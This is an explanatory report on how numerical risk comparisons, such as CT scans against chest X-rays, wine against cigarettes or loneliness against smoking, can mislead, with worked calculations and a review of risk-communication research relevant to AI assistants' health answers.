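# How AI assistants should compare risks in numbers without misleading people

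## What a risk comparison is and how it can mislead

A risk comparison shows how large one risk is by setting it beside another that the reader presumably knows better. Doctors, regulators and journalists have long used such comparisons to explain dangers, and people now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT how dangerous a scan, medicine or habit is.

Suppose someone asks an assistant before an operation how dangerous the general anaesthetic is. The assistant could say that the chance of dying from it is about the same as on a 60-mile motorbike ride, or about the same as an average person's chance of dying by accident or violence in ten days of ordinary life. Both answers are based on the same figure of 1 death in 100,000 anaesthetics. *Understanding uncertainty* (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010) makes the motorbike comparison. It also estimates the risk of ordinary life by dividing the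 18,000 deaths from "external causes" (accidents, murders, suicides and so on) in England and Wales in 2008 by a population of 54 million and by 365 days. The result is roughly one chance in a million per day, so the risk over ten days is about 1 in 100,000.

Both answers are true, but someone who thinks of motorbikes as deadly will probably find the motorbike answer frightening and the ten-day answer soothing, even though the risk from the anaesthetic is the same. The anaesthetic is the target risk, the one the person asked about. The motorbike ride and the ten days of ordinary life are reference risks, the ones used for comparison.

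### What a comparison is for

The choice of a reference risk can easily tilt the answer, but the usual reason for using one is that a bare probability means little to most people. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, part of a manual for chemical plant managers that the Chemical Manufacturers Association copyrighted in 1988, makes the point with an analogy to length. Most people have a solid grasp of how long three feet is, but few have a similar grasp of a lifetime risk of 0.047, which is a little under 1 in 20. A good comparison helps people understand the unfamiliar number by relating it to a familiar one.

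A comparison of risks needs more explanation than a comparison of lengths, because two risks with the same number can still differ in what the harm is, who is harmed, how soon, and after how much exposure. People may also have sound reasons to mind one more than the other.

### The terms

An absolute risk is the chance that an outcome happens to a stated group in a stated period. One death per 100,000 anaesthetics is an absolute risk measured per operation instead of over a period of time. The group matters as much as the number. For children, the Royal College of Anaesthetists, the British professional body, gives a risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

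Baseline risk is the absolute risk without the exposure or treatment in question, and relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. In an invented example from the 1988 manual, a factory's emissions raise the number of lung cancers in a community from 500 a year to 500.15. If a million people live there (the manual doesn't give the population), the baseline risk is 500 in a million a year, or 1 in 2,000. The relative risk is 500.15 divided by 500, or 1.0003. In absolute terms, the emissions add 0.15 cases a year, about one every seven years. A reader learns very little from a relative risk without knowing the baseline. Doubling the risk would raise those 500 cancers to 1,000, but it would raise anaesthetic deaths only from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000.

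A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ronald Howard suggested the unit in the 1970s. It is appealing because it turns small risks into whole numbers, so a 10-in-a-million risk of death from an anaesthetic becomes 10 micromorts. Spiegelhalter and Pearson add that the unit needs a measure of exposure, such as an operation, a mile or a day. For example, riding a motorbike for six miles carries a risk of about one micromort.

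Effective dose is radiation exposure weighted for the type of radiation and the organs that receive it, measured in millisieverts (mSv). Dorset County Hospital's *CT Imaging Procedures* (2026) lists a CT scan of the head at 1.4 mSv and a single chest X-ray at 0.014 mSv, so one head scan delivers the dose of 100 chest X-rays. This is a dose comparison, which compares amounts of exposure. By the hospital's figures, 1.4 mSv also equals about eight months of natural background radiation, 28 flights to Hong Kong, or 14,000 bananas (which are slightly radioactive). These comparisons don't show how likely the scan is to harm the patient. The hospital gives the risk of a fatal cancer from the head scan in a separate column, as 1 in 14,000.

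A verbal probability term is a word that stands for a probability. In the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Common events and risks in anaesthesia* (2019), "common" on the adult card means between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, which the College likens to someone in a street. On the children's card, "rare" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or one person in a small town. These words have fixed values only within the scale that defines them. For example, the Dorset display labels the 1 in 3,000 cancer risk of a chest CT "low risk", but an event with that probability is "rare" on the College's scale.

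### Wrong numbers, unmatched sides and unsupported verdicts

The simplest way a comparison can mislead is by including a wrong number. The Dorset display seems to contain one. For the X-rays, the scans and the flight, the hospital's cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, at about 1 in 20,000 per millisievert. At that rate, a banana, at 0.0001 mSv, would carry a risk of about 1 in 200 million, but the display lists "1 in a few million". An assistant that relied on the risk column could tell someone that a chest X-ray is two or three times as dangerous as a banana, when the doses differ by a factor of 140. This error is unlikely to harm anyone, since both risks are tiny, but it shows that a comparison can repeat a mistake from a reputable source, and that checking a figure against the neighbouring rows can catch it.

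A risk comparison can mislead even when its numbers are correct, if the two sides differ in outcome, population, period or amount of exposure. Few comparisons in ordinary use come close to matching on all four. *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, examines one from a news report. The news report stated that for anyone who lives for 20 years with more than about 25 picocuries per litre of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, the risk can equal or exceed the 2% risk of death in a car accident. The committee granted that a familiar risk may help people see how large an unfamiliar one is, but objected that the sentence does not specify the respective levels of exposure, leaves out consequences short of death, and uses a unit unfamiliar to most people. The sentence gives a concentration and a number of years for radon, but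 does not say whether the 2% applies to a year of driving or a lifetime.

Two risks with the same probability can still be very different. Spiegelhalter and Pearson estimated the risk of dying through a lapse in safety during a day in an English hospital at around 1 in 14,000, based on 3,735 reported deaths in a year, or about 10 a day, among some 135,000 people in hospital beds. Dorset gives the same figure for the risk of a fatal cancer from a head CT. An assistant could therefore write, with both numbers correct, that a head CT is as likely to kill as a day in hospital. But the hospital deaths happen soon after the lapse, to people who are already ill, while a cancer from a scan would appear years later, in someone who may have been well when scanned.

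Spiegelhalter and Pearson call comparisons between acute and chronic risks "tricky". They liken an acute risk to a ticket in a macabre lottery, which the survivor can throw away at the end of the day. With a chronic risk such as smoking, the tickets pile up, and every day's draw includes all of them.

Even a reference that looks fixed, such as a year of background radiation, can differ between sources. Dorset gives a CT of the abdomen and pelvis as 6.7 mSv, or three years of background radiation. *Effective radiation dose in adults*, a page on the American patient website RadiologyInfo, gives the same kind of scan as 7.7 mSv, or 2.6 years. The larger dose is equated with the shorter time because Dorset uses the British average background of 2.2 mSv a year, while the American figures imply about 3. Each source is internally consistent, but an assistant that combined the American dose with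 the British background would get three and a half years, and a reader given only the years couldn't tell why the figures differed.

The last way a comparison can mislead is through an acceptability claim, a stated or implied conclusion that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than another. This can happen even when the data contain no error or mismatch. In the classic example from the *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* manual, a company spokesman tells residents at a public meeting that the factory's emissions endanger them less than their drive to the meeting or the cigarette they smoked during the break. Listeners take this to mean that the emissions must be more acceptable than driving or smoking, and that people who drive or smoke have given up their right to object. The manual calls this "a false argument, based on a flawed premise".

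The mistake is to assume that a risk's size alone determines whether it is acceptable. Drivers benefit from driving, choose to do it and have some control over the outcome, while the factory's neighbours may have no benefit, choice or control. The National Academies committee likewise said that comparison can help people grasp an unfamiliar magnitude but cannot by itself establish what level of risk is acceptable, because other factors also matter, such as whether the risk is voluntary and how much people dread it.

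Unlike the spokesman, an assistant has no factory to defend, which probably removes some of the resentment that the manual traces largely to distrust of the company's motives. But the inference is still faulty. A patient who hears that a scan is "only" as risky as some everyday activity has been told both the size of the risk and that it is acceptable, and may find it harder to say that the scan seems unnecessary.

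A risk comparison can subtly imply a judgment about whether a risk is worth worrying about. Spiegelhalter and Pearson describe a micromort as the average daily "ration" of lethal risk, one "which we do not unduly worry about". This is harmless enough when explaining the unit, but in an answer about anaesthesia it would suggest that ten micromorts are nothing to worry about either, which does not follow from the arithmetic.

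A risk comparison can alarm people as easily as it can reassure them. In the Radio Times' *Living dangerously* (2012), Spiegelhalter put a tandem skydive at around 7 micromorts, about the same as travelling 40 miles by motorbike, cycling 100 miles or running a marathon. An assistant asked about the dangers of a marathon could therefore compare it to a long bicycle ride or to a skydive, and choosing the skydive would in effect advise the person against running.

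These faults suggest two standards, faithfulness and appropriateness. A comparison is faithful if it matches the evidence on the size, terms and certainty of both risks. Wrong numbers, unmatched sides and false precision all make it unfaithful. For example, according to the American radiation page, the doses it lists vary greatly with the patient's size and the machine, so an answer that omits this warning presents them as more precise than the source does. A comparison is appropriate if it serves the question asked and leaves the person to judge whether a risk is acceptable. A claim about acceptability that the numbers cannot support makes the comparison inappropriate, even if every figure is right.

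An answer can also be inappropriate because it compares the wrong risk. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Risks and side effects* leaflet, from November 2024, reports that of every 100,000 people, 1 died from the anaesthetic and 14 died from complications of the surgery. The patient in the opening example asked about the anaesthetic, and both answers dealt with that. If the patient wanted to know the chance of not surviving the operation, both answers left out the larger part of it.

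### How many people ask

Health questions are now a large part of what people ask AI assistants. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Some of those reasons lead naturally to questions about risk, such as getting information about treatments (22% of adults) and getting help in deciding whether to go to a doctor (15%). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week.

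Neither source separates questions about the size of a risk from other questions, so it is unknown how many people receive risk comparisons from an assistant. In the Pew survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health information call it extremely or very helpful, and only 5% find it of little or no help. These ratings don't show whether the answers mislead, because someone left with a false idea of a risk will often be just as pleased with the answer.

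Calculation can show whether the numbers in a comparison support the impression it gives. Expert rankings of comparison types record what experienced communicators expect to work, and experiments with lay readers can test those expectations. Audits can show how language models express risk, and reader studies can show what people take from AI health answers. But few of these audits and studies look directly at comparisons between two risks, so conclusions about assistants rely heavily on research into human communicators.

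## What calculation shows: correct numbers that give a false picture

An assistant can catch many faulty comparisons before anyone reads them by recalculating them with another reputable figure for one side, or for another outcome, group or period. If the answer changes a lot, the comparison depends on a choice that the reader can't see.

### One scan, 100 or 500 chest X-rays

Suppose a patient asks an assistant how much radiation a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis involves. A figure of 10 millisieverts (mSv) is easy to find. RadiologyInfo's handout *Radiation Dose in X-Ray and CT Exams* (2019) gave it for this scan. GPnotebook's *CXR (exposure to radiation)*, a page for healthcare professionals, gives it for a scan of the abdomen alone. Few patients know what a millisievert is, so the assistant might convert the dose into chest X-rays.

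The number of chest X-rays that match the scan's dose depends heavily on the dose assumed for one X-ray. RadiologyInfo's current page, *Radiation Dose*, gives 0.1 mSv, which makes the scan equal to 100 X-rays. *What are the Radiation Risks from CT?*, a page from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives 0.02 mSv, which makes it equal to 500.

Part of the gap arises because some sources count one picture as a chest X-ray and others count two. The FDA's figure is for a single picture, taken from back to front. WikEM's *Radiation risk from medical imaging*, a page on a wiki for emergency medicine, also lists 0.1 mSv but labels it as two views. GPnotebook gives 0.02 mSv for the back-to-front picture and 0.04 mSv for a side view. The pair adds up to 0.06 mSv, so the scan delivers the same dose as about 167 pairs. The number of views therefore explains a factor of three in the fivefold gap.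 The rest presumably reflects different machines, patients and methods of estimation.

| Reference | Dose | A 10 mSv scan equals |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, RadiologyInfo | 0.1 mSv | 100 X-rays |
| Chest X-ray, front and side, GPnotebook | 0.06 mSv | 167 pairs |
| Chest X-ray, single view, FDA | 0.02 mSv | 500 X-rays |
| Chest X-ray, single view, Dorset County Hospital | 0.014 mSv | 714 X-rays |
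| American background radiation, RadiologyInfo | 3 mSv a year | 3.3 years |
| British background radiation, GPnotebook | 2.5 mSv a year | 4 years |
| British background radiation, Dorset County Hospital | 2.2 mSv a year | 4.5 years |

The chest X-ray is a poor unit for this purpose because its dose is so small. Doses of 0.1 and 0.02 mSv differ by only 0.08 mSv, or about ten days of American background radiation, yet 10 mSv equals 100 chest X-rays at the first dose and 500 at the second. A year of background radiation varies less, but it still differs both between and within countries. By RadiologyInfo's figures, people at high altitude in Colorado get about 1.5 mSv more a year than people near sea level, so 10 mSv also equals the extra radiation from nearly seven years there.

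A comparison can still mislead when both numbers come from the same source. RadiologyInfo now lists the scan at 7.7 mSv, which equals 77 chest X-rays at the dose it gives for one. Dorset County Hospital lists the scan at 6.7 mSv, which equals 479 chest X-rays at the hospital's own figure. A patient who read both could reasonably think the English scan gives six times as much radiation, when it gives slightly less.

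### From dose to cancer risk

None of these dose comparisons gives the chance of harm. That is usually estimated with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. On that assumption, the FDA estimates that a 10 mSv scan may add about 1 chance in 2,000 of a fatal cancer.

At the same ratio of risk to dose, a 0.02 mSv chest X-ray carries a risk of 1 in a million, and 500 of them add up to 1 in 2,000. A 0.1 mSv chest X-ray carries a risk of 1 in 200,000, and 100 of them also add up to 1 in 2,000. The fivefold disagreement about the dose of a chest X-ray therefore does not affect the scan's risk.

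The FDA puts the natural risk of fatal cancer in the United States at about 1 in 5, or 400 in 2,000, so the scan raises the total to 401 in 2,000. An assistant could express this as a rise from 20% to 20.05%, a relative risk of 1.0025, or the equivalent of 500 chest X-rays. If a million people had the scan, the model would predict 500 extra deaths. For this reason, the FDA considers even a small individual risk a possible public health concern when large numbers of people have screening scans of uncertain benefit.

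The 1 in 2,000 is much less certain than it looks. The FDA calls the model a conservative approach for radiation protection. One extra death among 400 is so hard to detect that a direct test would need millions of people and many years. Some Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, with estimated doses of 5 to 20 mSv, do show a small increase in cancer deaths. Other scientists believe that low doses cause no cancer, which the FDA describes as a minority view. A patient's actual dose can also be two or three times larger or smaller than the typical value. A factor of three either way would put the risk between about 1 in 670 and 1 in 6,000, even if the model is correct.

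Under the linear model, background radiation also causes cancer, so comparing the scan to "four and a half years of natural background radiation" doesn't show that the scan is harmless. It may sound like no risk at all because everyone lives with background radiation. But Dorset County Hospital lists the risk from a year of it as 1 in 9,000, so four and a half years carry a risk of 1 in 2,000, the same as the scan. Even these two risks may not be equal, because the scan delivers its dose all at once while the background dose is spread over years, and scientists disagree about the effect of low dose rates.

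The 1 in 2,000 figure is also an average, so a particular patient's risk can be higher or lower. According to an older FDA article, the lifetime risk is higher for people exposed at a younger age, and somewhat higher for women than for men of the same age. WikEM says the cancer typically appears one or two decades after exposure, or later. A ten-year-old has plenty of time to develop it, but many 85-year-olds do not, so the average is probably too low for the child and too high for the older person.

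WikEM also estimates the added cancer risk from a two-view chest X-ray separately for men (1 in 197,628) and women (1 in 147,929). The estimate for women is about a third higher, which fits the FDA's description, but six digits are far too precise for a risk that depends on an uncertain dose and an unproven model. RadiologyInfo quotes a warning from the International Commission on Radiological Protection that effective dose has "severe limitations" for assessing patients, particularly when the radiation reaches only parts of the body, as it does in X-ray imaging.

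Expressing a CT scan's radiation dose as a number of chest X-rays also leaves out a harm unrelated to radiation. One of the two main risks of CT that the FDA lists is a benign or incidental finding that leads to unneeded, possibly invasive, follow-up tests.

### How many cigarettes are in a bottle of wine

One advantage of cigarettes over chest X-rays as a reference is that most people already know smoking is dangerous. Hydes, Burton and colleagues (2019) used cigarettes in *A comparison of gender-linked population cancer risks between alcohol and tobacco* to explain the much less familiar link between alcohol and cancer. They cite a survey of 2,100 adults in which only 13% named cancer as a risk of hazardous drinking.

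The researchers started from the British lifetime risk of each cancer. They subtracted the share due to alcohol and tobacco to get a baseline for people who neither drink nor smoke, then multiplied that baseline by the percentage increase in risk from each habit. A bottle of wine a week adds about 10 cancers per 1,000 men and 14 per 1,000 women over a lifetime, while ten cigarettes a week add 21 per 1,000 men and 15 per 1,000 women. The ratio of 10 to 21 means that a bottle adds about as much cancer risk as five cigarettes for men, and the ratio of 14 to 15 means that it adds about as much as nine or ten for women.

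The calculation compares a bottle of wine with five or ten cigarettes a week, but the average British smoker has around 80. An assistant that shortened the result to "a bottle of wine is like smoking" would imply a habit at least eight times as heavy as the one in the calculation.

The women's figure is twice the men's for two reasons. Wine adds more cancers in women, because breast cancer accounts for 55% of their extra cases. Cigarettes also add fewer cancers in women than in men, so it takes more of them to match the wine's risk. If cigarettes were as dangerous for women as for men, a bottle of wine would equal fewer than seven cigarettes for women. Without breast cancer, it would equal about four.

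The researchers tested the result by halving their estimates of the effects of alcohol and tobacco on the cancers that both can cause. The men's figure fell to four cigarettes and the women's stayed at ten. They gave no confidence intervals because they thought these would suggest a precision that the data lacked. They also had to extrapolate the risk of ten cigarettes a week, since the lightest smokers in the underlying studies generally smoked about 35.

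Counting a different outcome changes the answer. *A drink equals how many cigarettes?* (Jaswal, Sohi and colleagues, 2024) used Canadian data and counted deaths at age 75 or younger. It found that one drink a day, which over a week is slightly more alcohol than the British bottle, was equivalent to 0.4 cigarettes a day, or about three a week, for both men and women. For men, this corresponds to 6 deaths per 1,000 lifetimes, with an uncertainty interval from about −1 to 14, so the data are compatible with a drink a day being equivalent to anywhere from no cigarettes to about six a week.

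The risk added by each drink or cigarette depends on how many a person has a day. In the Canadian figures, men who have five drinks a day suffer 12 times as many early deaths from alcohol as men who have one. With cigarettes, the first adds the most to the risk of heart disease. *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke*, by Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 141 cohort studies. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, it found that men who smoked 1, 5 or 20 cigarettes a day had a 48%, 58% or 104% higher risk of coronary heart disease, respectively, than men who had never smoked. One cigarette a day thus carried nearly half the added risk of 20.

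The pattern looks similar for deaths from all causes. The National Cancer Institute's *No Safe Level of Smoking* reports a 64% higher risk of earlier death for people who averaged less than one cigarette a day over their lifetimes, and 87% for those who smoked one to ten. Jaswal and colleagues, citing other large cohort studies, assumed that risk rises in a straight line with the number of cigarettes. If the first cigarettes do the most harm, that assumption understates the risk of light smoking, and a drink is as risky as fewer cigarettes than they calculated.

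Hydes and colleagues write that they are not calling moderate drinking equivalent to smoking, and that including heart, lung and liver disease would probably change their conclusions a great deal. They add that their figures are population averages, so the wine and the cigarettes may not carry the same cancer risk for a given person. An assistant could keep most of this in one sentence: "Among 1,000 women who don't smoke, a bottle of wine a week adds about 14 cancers over a lifetime, roughly as many as ten cigarettes a week would."

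### Loneliness and 15 cigarettes a day

The claim that loneliness is as bad for you as smoking 15 cigarettes a day has a weaker basis. It goes back to *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010), which pooled 148 studies of 308,849 people. Over an average of 7.5 years, people with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of survival. The researchers took the smoking figure from a separate meta-analysis.

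The 50% figure combines very different measures. Living alone had an odds ratio of 1.19, with a confidence interval that included no effect. Loneliness, the feeling of being isolated, had a ratio of 1.45. The highest ratio, 1.91, was for complex measures of social integration, which combine factors such as marriage, the size of a person's network and how much they take part in it.

A graphic from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *Lacking social connection is as dangerous as smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day*, plots lack of social connection at about 0.64 and smoking at about 0.52. The scale appears to be the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, and the graphic seems to use the largest odds ratio from the 2010 paper, 1.91. The logarithm of 1.91 is 0.65, and its confidence interval converts almost exactly to the one in the graphic. On the same scale, loneliness would be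 at 0.37, well below smoking.

Later versions dropped the remaining qualifications. The web page *Health Risks of Loneliness*, from Aneurin Bevan University Health Board in Wales, leaves out "up to" and applies the comparison to loneliness and living alone as well as to poor social connections. In July 2026, a University of Michigan news item also repeated the figure of 15 cigarettes without "up to".

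The BBC programme *More or Less*, which checks statistics in the news, traced the claim in April 2024 and found that the smoking half of the comparison was also imprecise. The smoking figure came from a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which "light" smokers had about a 50% higher risk of premature death. Five of those studies defined light smoking as fewer than 10 cigarettes a day, five as fewer than 15 and one as fewer than 21, so few of the light smokers can have smoked 15. "Medium" smokers, who smoked between 10 and 25 a day, had a risk more than 100% higher. The same source would therefore support the claim that a lack of social connection is about half as bad as smoking 15 cigarettes a day.

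The BBC also made a mistake when it reported 50% higher odds of survival as "50% more likely to be alive". On average, 29% of the participants in the 2010 analysis died during follow-up. If the two groups were equal in size, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that about 25% of the well-connected people died (odds of 1 to 3) and 33% of the others (odds of 1 to 2). The well-connected would then be only about 12% more likely to be alive, and the others about a third more likely to have died. An article in The Conversation suggested that the cigarette analogy might be sensationalist, but it also reported that lonely people were 50% more likely to die prematurely.

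A fairer test measures both risks in the same people. Batty, Zaninotto and colleagues did this in *Are a lack of social relationships and cigarette smoking really equally powerful...* (2021), using 466,876 participants in UK Biobank and 7,505 in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing. They ranked people on each risk factor and compared the death rates at the two ends of the ranking. In both studies, smoking had the strongest link with death from all causes, followed by social isolation and then loneliness. Isolation came close to smoking only for deaths from cardiovascular disease. These results count against the general claim that a lack of social relationships is as dangerous as smoking, but they can't test the figure of 15 cigarettes a day because the method doesn't isolate people who smoke that many.

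Estimates for loneliness itself vary widely. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, a 2025 meta-analysis of studies of older adults, found a 14% increase in mortality. A Norwegian study, *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, found increases of about 50%, with wide margins of error. Someone could compare the 14% with the National Cancer Institute's 64% for smoking less than one cigarette a day and conclude that loneliness is less harmful than a single daily cigarette. That would be no better than the original claim, because it also compares figures from different studies of different people.

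The causal evidence is also stronger for smoking, which is among the best-documented causes of disease. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues acknowledge that causality is hard to establish for social relationships, partly because researchers can't randomly assign people to be isolated.

### Processed meat in the same category as tobacco

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), placed processed meat in Group 1, which also contains tobacco smoking and asbestos. An assistant that reports this is correct, but the category grades the evidence that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, as WHO's *Cancer* page on red and processed meat explains. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), a study of how language models put probabilities into words, cites the widespread alarm that followed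 the classification as an example of poor risk communication and attributes the alarm largely to the failure to make this distinction clear.

Red meat shows how little the category depends on the size of the risk. IARC put it one step lower than processed meat, as a probable cause of cancer, because the evidence was weaker. The European Food Information Council's *Red and processed meats and the risks of cancer* gives almost the same relative increase in bowel cancer risk for both: 17% for people who eat more than 100 grams of red meat a day, and 18% for 50 grams of processed meat a day.

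In absolute terms, EUFIC translates the 18% into about 65 bowel cancers over a lifetime per 1,000 people who eat a lot of processed meat, against 55 per 1,000 who eat little, or 10 extra cases. The Union for International Cancer Control (UICC) counts only cancers up to age 65 and gets 34 per 1,000 people who eat 50 grams a day, against 29 per 1,000 who eat none, or 5 extra cases. The relative risk is the same, but the shorter period halves the number of extra cases. Both calculations assume that the meat accounts for the whole difference between the groups, which UICC calls a strong assumption.

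How much worse smoking is than eating processed meat depends on which numbers are compared. *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, from Harvard's Nutrition Source, puts smokers' lung cancer risk at about 20 times that of non-smokers. Dividing 20 by 1.18, the relative risk for processed meat, makes smoking 17 times as bad. Comparing only the increases, 1,900% and 18%, makes it about 100 times as bad. Harvard also cites 1 million deaths a year from tobacco and 34,000 from high intake of processed meat, a ratio of 29. Dana Loomis, an IARC researcher, told Euronews (2015) that tobacco's risk was ten times larger.

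All four numbers support the conclusion that smoking is far more dangerous, but none of them reliably measures how much more. Lung cancer and bowel cancer have different baselines, and the death totals depend on how many people smoke or eat processed meat as well as on the risk to each person. As a rough check, the cancer figures from Hydes and colleagues imply that five cigarettes a week would cause about ten extra cancers per 1,000 men, and most smokers smoke far more than that.

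### Where the two sides differ

These examples contain six kinds of mismatch that someone checking an assistant's answer could look for:

- Outcome: a bottle of wine a week is worth five or ten cigarettes if the outcome is getting cancer, but a similar amount of alcohol is worth about three if it is dying by 75.
- Population: 10 mSv equals 3.3 years of background radiation for an average American and 4.5 for an average Briton.
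- Period: 50 grams of processed meat a day adds about 5 bowel cancers per 1,000 people by age 65, and about 10 over a lifetime.
- Amount of exposure: the "15 cigarettes a day" in the loneliness claim describes a group of smokers who mostly had fewer.
- Certainty: smoking is a proven cause of early death, while loneliness is a correlate that may be a cause. With processed meat and tobacco the certainty does match, but people can mistake it for equal danger.
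- Average against personal risk: the estimate of 1 fatal cancer in 2,000 scans is the same for a child and an 85-year-old, though their risks differ.

Calculation cannot show what readers conclude from a comparison. A patient who hears that a scan gives the same radiation dose as 500 chest X-rays might refuse it, or might feel reassured because they think chest X-rays are harmless. Researchers have to test comparisons on readers to find out, as some did with radiation comparisons in Japan.

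## The expert ranking of risk comparisons and the tests it failed

Experts advised communicators on which risk comparisons to use before anyone had tested that advice on the public. In *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) ranked 14 types of comparison for chemical plant managers who had to explain their emissions to neighbours. The Chemical Manufacturers Association commissioned the manual. Sandman later said that the association mostly wanted the appendices, which include ready-made tables of risks, and that the three authors wrote the rest "to soften them".

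### Fourteen types in five ranks

The manual's examples are about a fictional plant in a town of 3,500 people. The plant makes ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise surgical instruments.

| Rank | Types of comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at two times; a risk and a standard; different estimates of the same risk | The risk is 40% lower than a year ago, when the plant installed scrubbers |
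| 2 | Doing something and not doing it; alternative solutions to one problem; the same risk in other places | The only known substitute for ethylene oxide carries a risk 50 times higher |
| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source of a harm and all sources of it | About 875 residents will get cancer anyway, and in one of 130 such towns the emissions would make it 876 |
| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; workers' and neighbours' risks; other risks from the same source; other causes of the same disease | One chest X-ray a year carries twice the cancer risk of the emissions |
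| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | Death by lightning is at least 140 times as likely as a cancer from the emissions |

The ranking predicts how acceptable people in the community will find each type of comparison, not how well they will understand the risk. According to *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, the chapter that sets out the ranking, the top types strain trust between manager and public the least, while the bottom ones look like attempts to decide for people that a risk is acceptable. The authors base the ranking on "experience" and allow a low-ranking comparison when nothing else will make the point. Sandman has since conceded that research did not support all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", though he stands by its warning about the worst comparisons.

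The ranking concerns acceptance, so it doesn't show whether a comparison's numbers match. One of the manual's own examples equates the emissions' risk with that of four hours in Denver, where the altitude brings more radiation. In most of the examples, the emissions' risk is up to 0.007 cancers among 3,500 people over 70 years, or 2 in a million for each person. RadiologyInfo's figure for the extra radiation in Colorado and the FDA's ratio of risk to dose give a risk of about 1 in 29 million for four hours in Denver. That is roughly the risk from one year of emissions, and matching all 70 years would take about ten days in Denver. The manual is also confusing about the period, because it introduces the plant with the same 0.007 cancers "per year".

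### Why a smaller risk can still be unacceptable

The case against comparing unrelated risks rests on logic as well as on how audiences react. In *Fallacies of risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson named the underlying error the sheer size fallacy. Curry (2013) reprints an excerpt that sets out the argument: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, so people should accept Y. Hansson also lists the converse fallacy of rejecting a risk because it is larger than one that people already reject.

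*Common Misconceptions About Risk Communication*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1989 report, gives a good counterexample. Driving killed about 240 Americans per million each year, and fire about a tenth as many. Someone who accepts the risk of driving should still be careful with a gas stove. That decision depends on both the size of the fire risk and how easily the homeowner can reduce it, and the driving figure gives no information about how easy that is.

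An appendix to the manual lists 18 factors that raise or lower public concern, including dread, choice, personal control, familiarity, effects on children, and whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefits. Driving differs from factory emissions on most of these, but Covello and colleagues think peanut butter may be an even worse comparison. Few people consider peanut butter dangerous, though it can contain aflatoxin, a poison from mould. A manager who tells mothers that the emissions are safer than the peanut butter sandwiches they give their children will seem patronising and hard to believe.

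The 18 factors describe what worries people, and not all of them are good reasons to worry. An unfair split of risks and benefits is a good reason to object to a factory. Heavy media attention, also on the list, may explain why people object without giving them a good reason to.

Hansson has also proposed that a comparison of two alternatives bears on acceptability to the extent that one can replace the other. Johnson (2002) quotes this test in *Comparing Bottled Water and Tap Water*. A comparison between driving and a factory's emissions fails it, because nobody can get rid of the emissions by giving up driving. A patient may well be able to have an ultrasound instead of a CT scan, and the difference between their risks is then one reason among several to prefer one of them.

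### The case for comparing unrelated risks

Comparisons of unrelated risks have had serious defenders. Victor Rothschild, a zoologist who had headed the British government's policy unit, defended them in a televised BBC lecture, published as *Risk* (Rothschild, 1978). He thought it was pointless to panic about a risk before comparing it with others that don't worry us but perhaps should.

The next year Cohen and Lee (1979), in *Catalog of risks*, put many hazards on one scale, including radiation, accidents, diseases, tobacco, coffee, saccharin and the contraceptive pill. Their unit was loss of life expectancy, the time by which a hazard shortens the average life. *How To Rank Risks*, from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), gives later figures of this kind: 4.4 years for heart disease, 3.4 years for cancer and 250 days for stroke. Unlike a count of deaths, this unit gives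 more weight to a death at 30 than to one at 80. But the figures are averages over everyone, most of whom will not die of a stroke, and they leave out years of disability.

Such a list can help someone decide what to worry about first, such as a person who frets about saccharin and ignores high blood pressure. It becomes a problem when people treat it as a verdict on the items near the bottom. People who refuse to rank hazards by days of life lost may be confused about the numbers, or they may care about something the unit leaves out, and the list can't show which.

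*Nature* replied to Rothschild in a 1978 editorial, "Rothschild's numerate arrogance", calling such comparisons "the kindergarten of risk". The bottom rank in 1988 therefore reflected an existing dispute, and neither side had much evidence about how the public interpreted these comparisons.

### Surveys that contradicted the ranking

In the first test, reported in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups of people to judge 14 statements from the manual, one for each type. Each participant imagined that a friend who managed an ethylene oxide plant elsewhere was preparing a talk to local residents and wanted an opinion on each statement. Participants rated, among other things, how clear and reassuring each statement was, whether it would build trust, and whether it belonged in the talk. Their judgments did not correlate with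 the manual's ranking.

Slovic and Covello, two of the manual's three authors, replied with Nancy Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons* (1990). They admitted that the result surprised them, particularly the fairly good ratings for unrelated risks, and allowed that earlier criticism of such comparisons "may have been misplaced". But they had two objections to the test. First, the scenario was calm, and they expected comparisons with unrelated risks to do worse as an audience became more hostile. Second, the statement about unrelated risks was unusually polite. It said that its only purpose was to put the risk in context, whereas real comparisons of this type often go on to argue that people should accept the risk.

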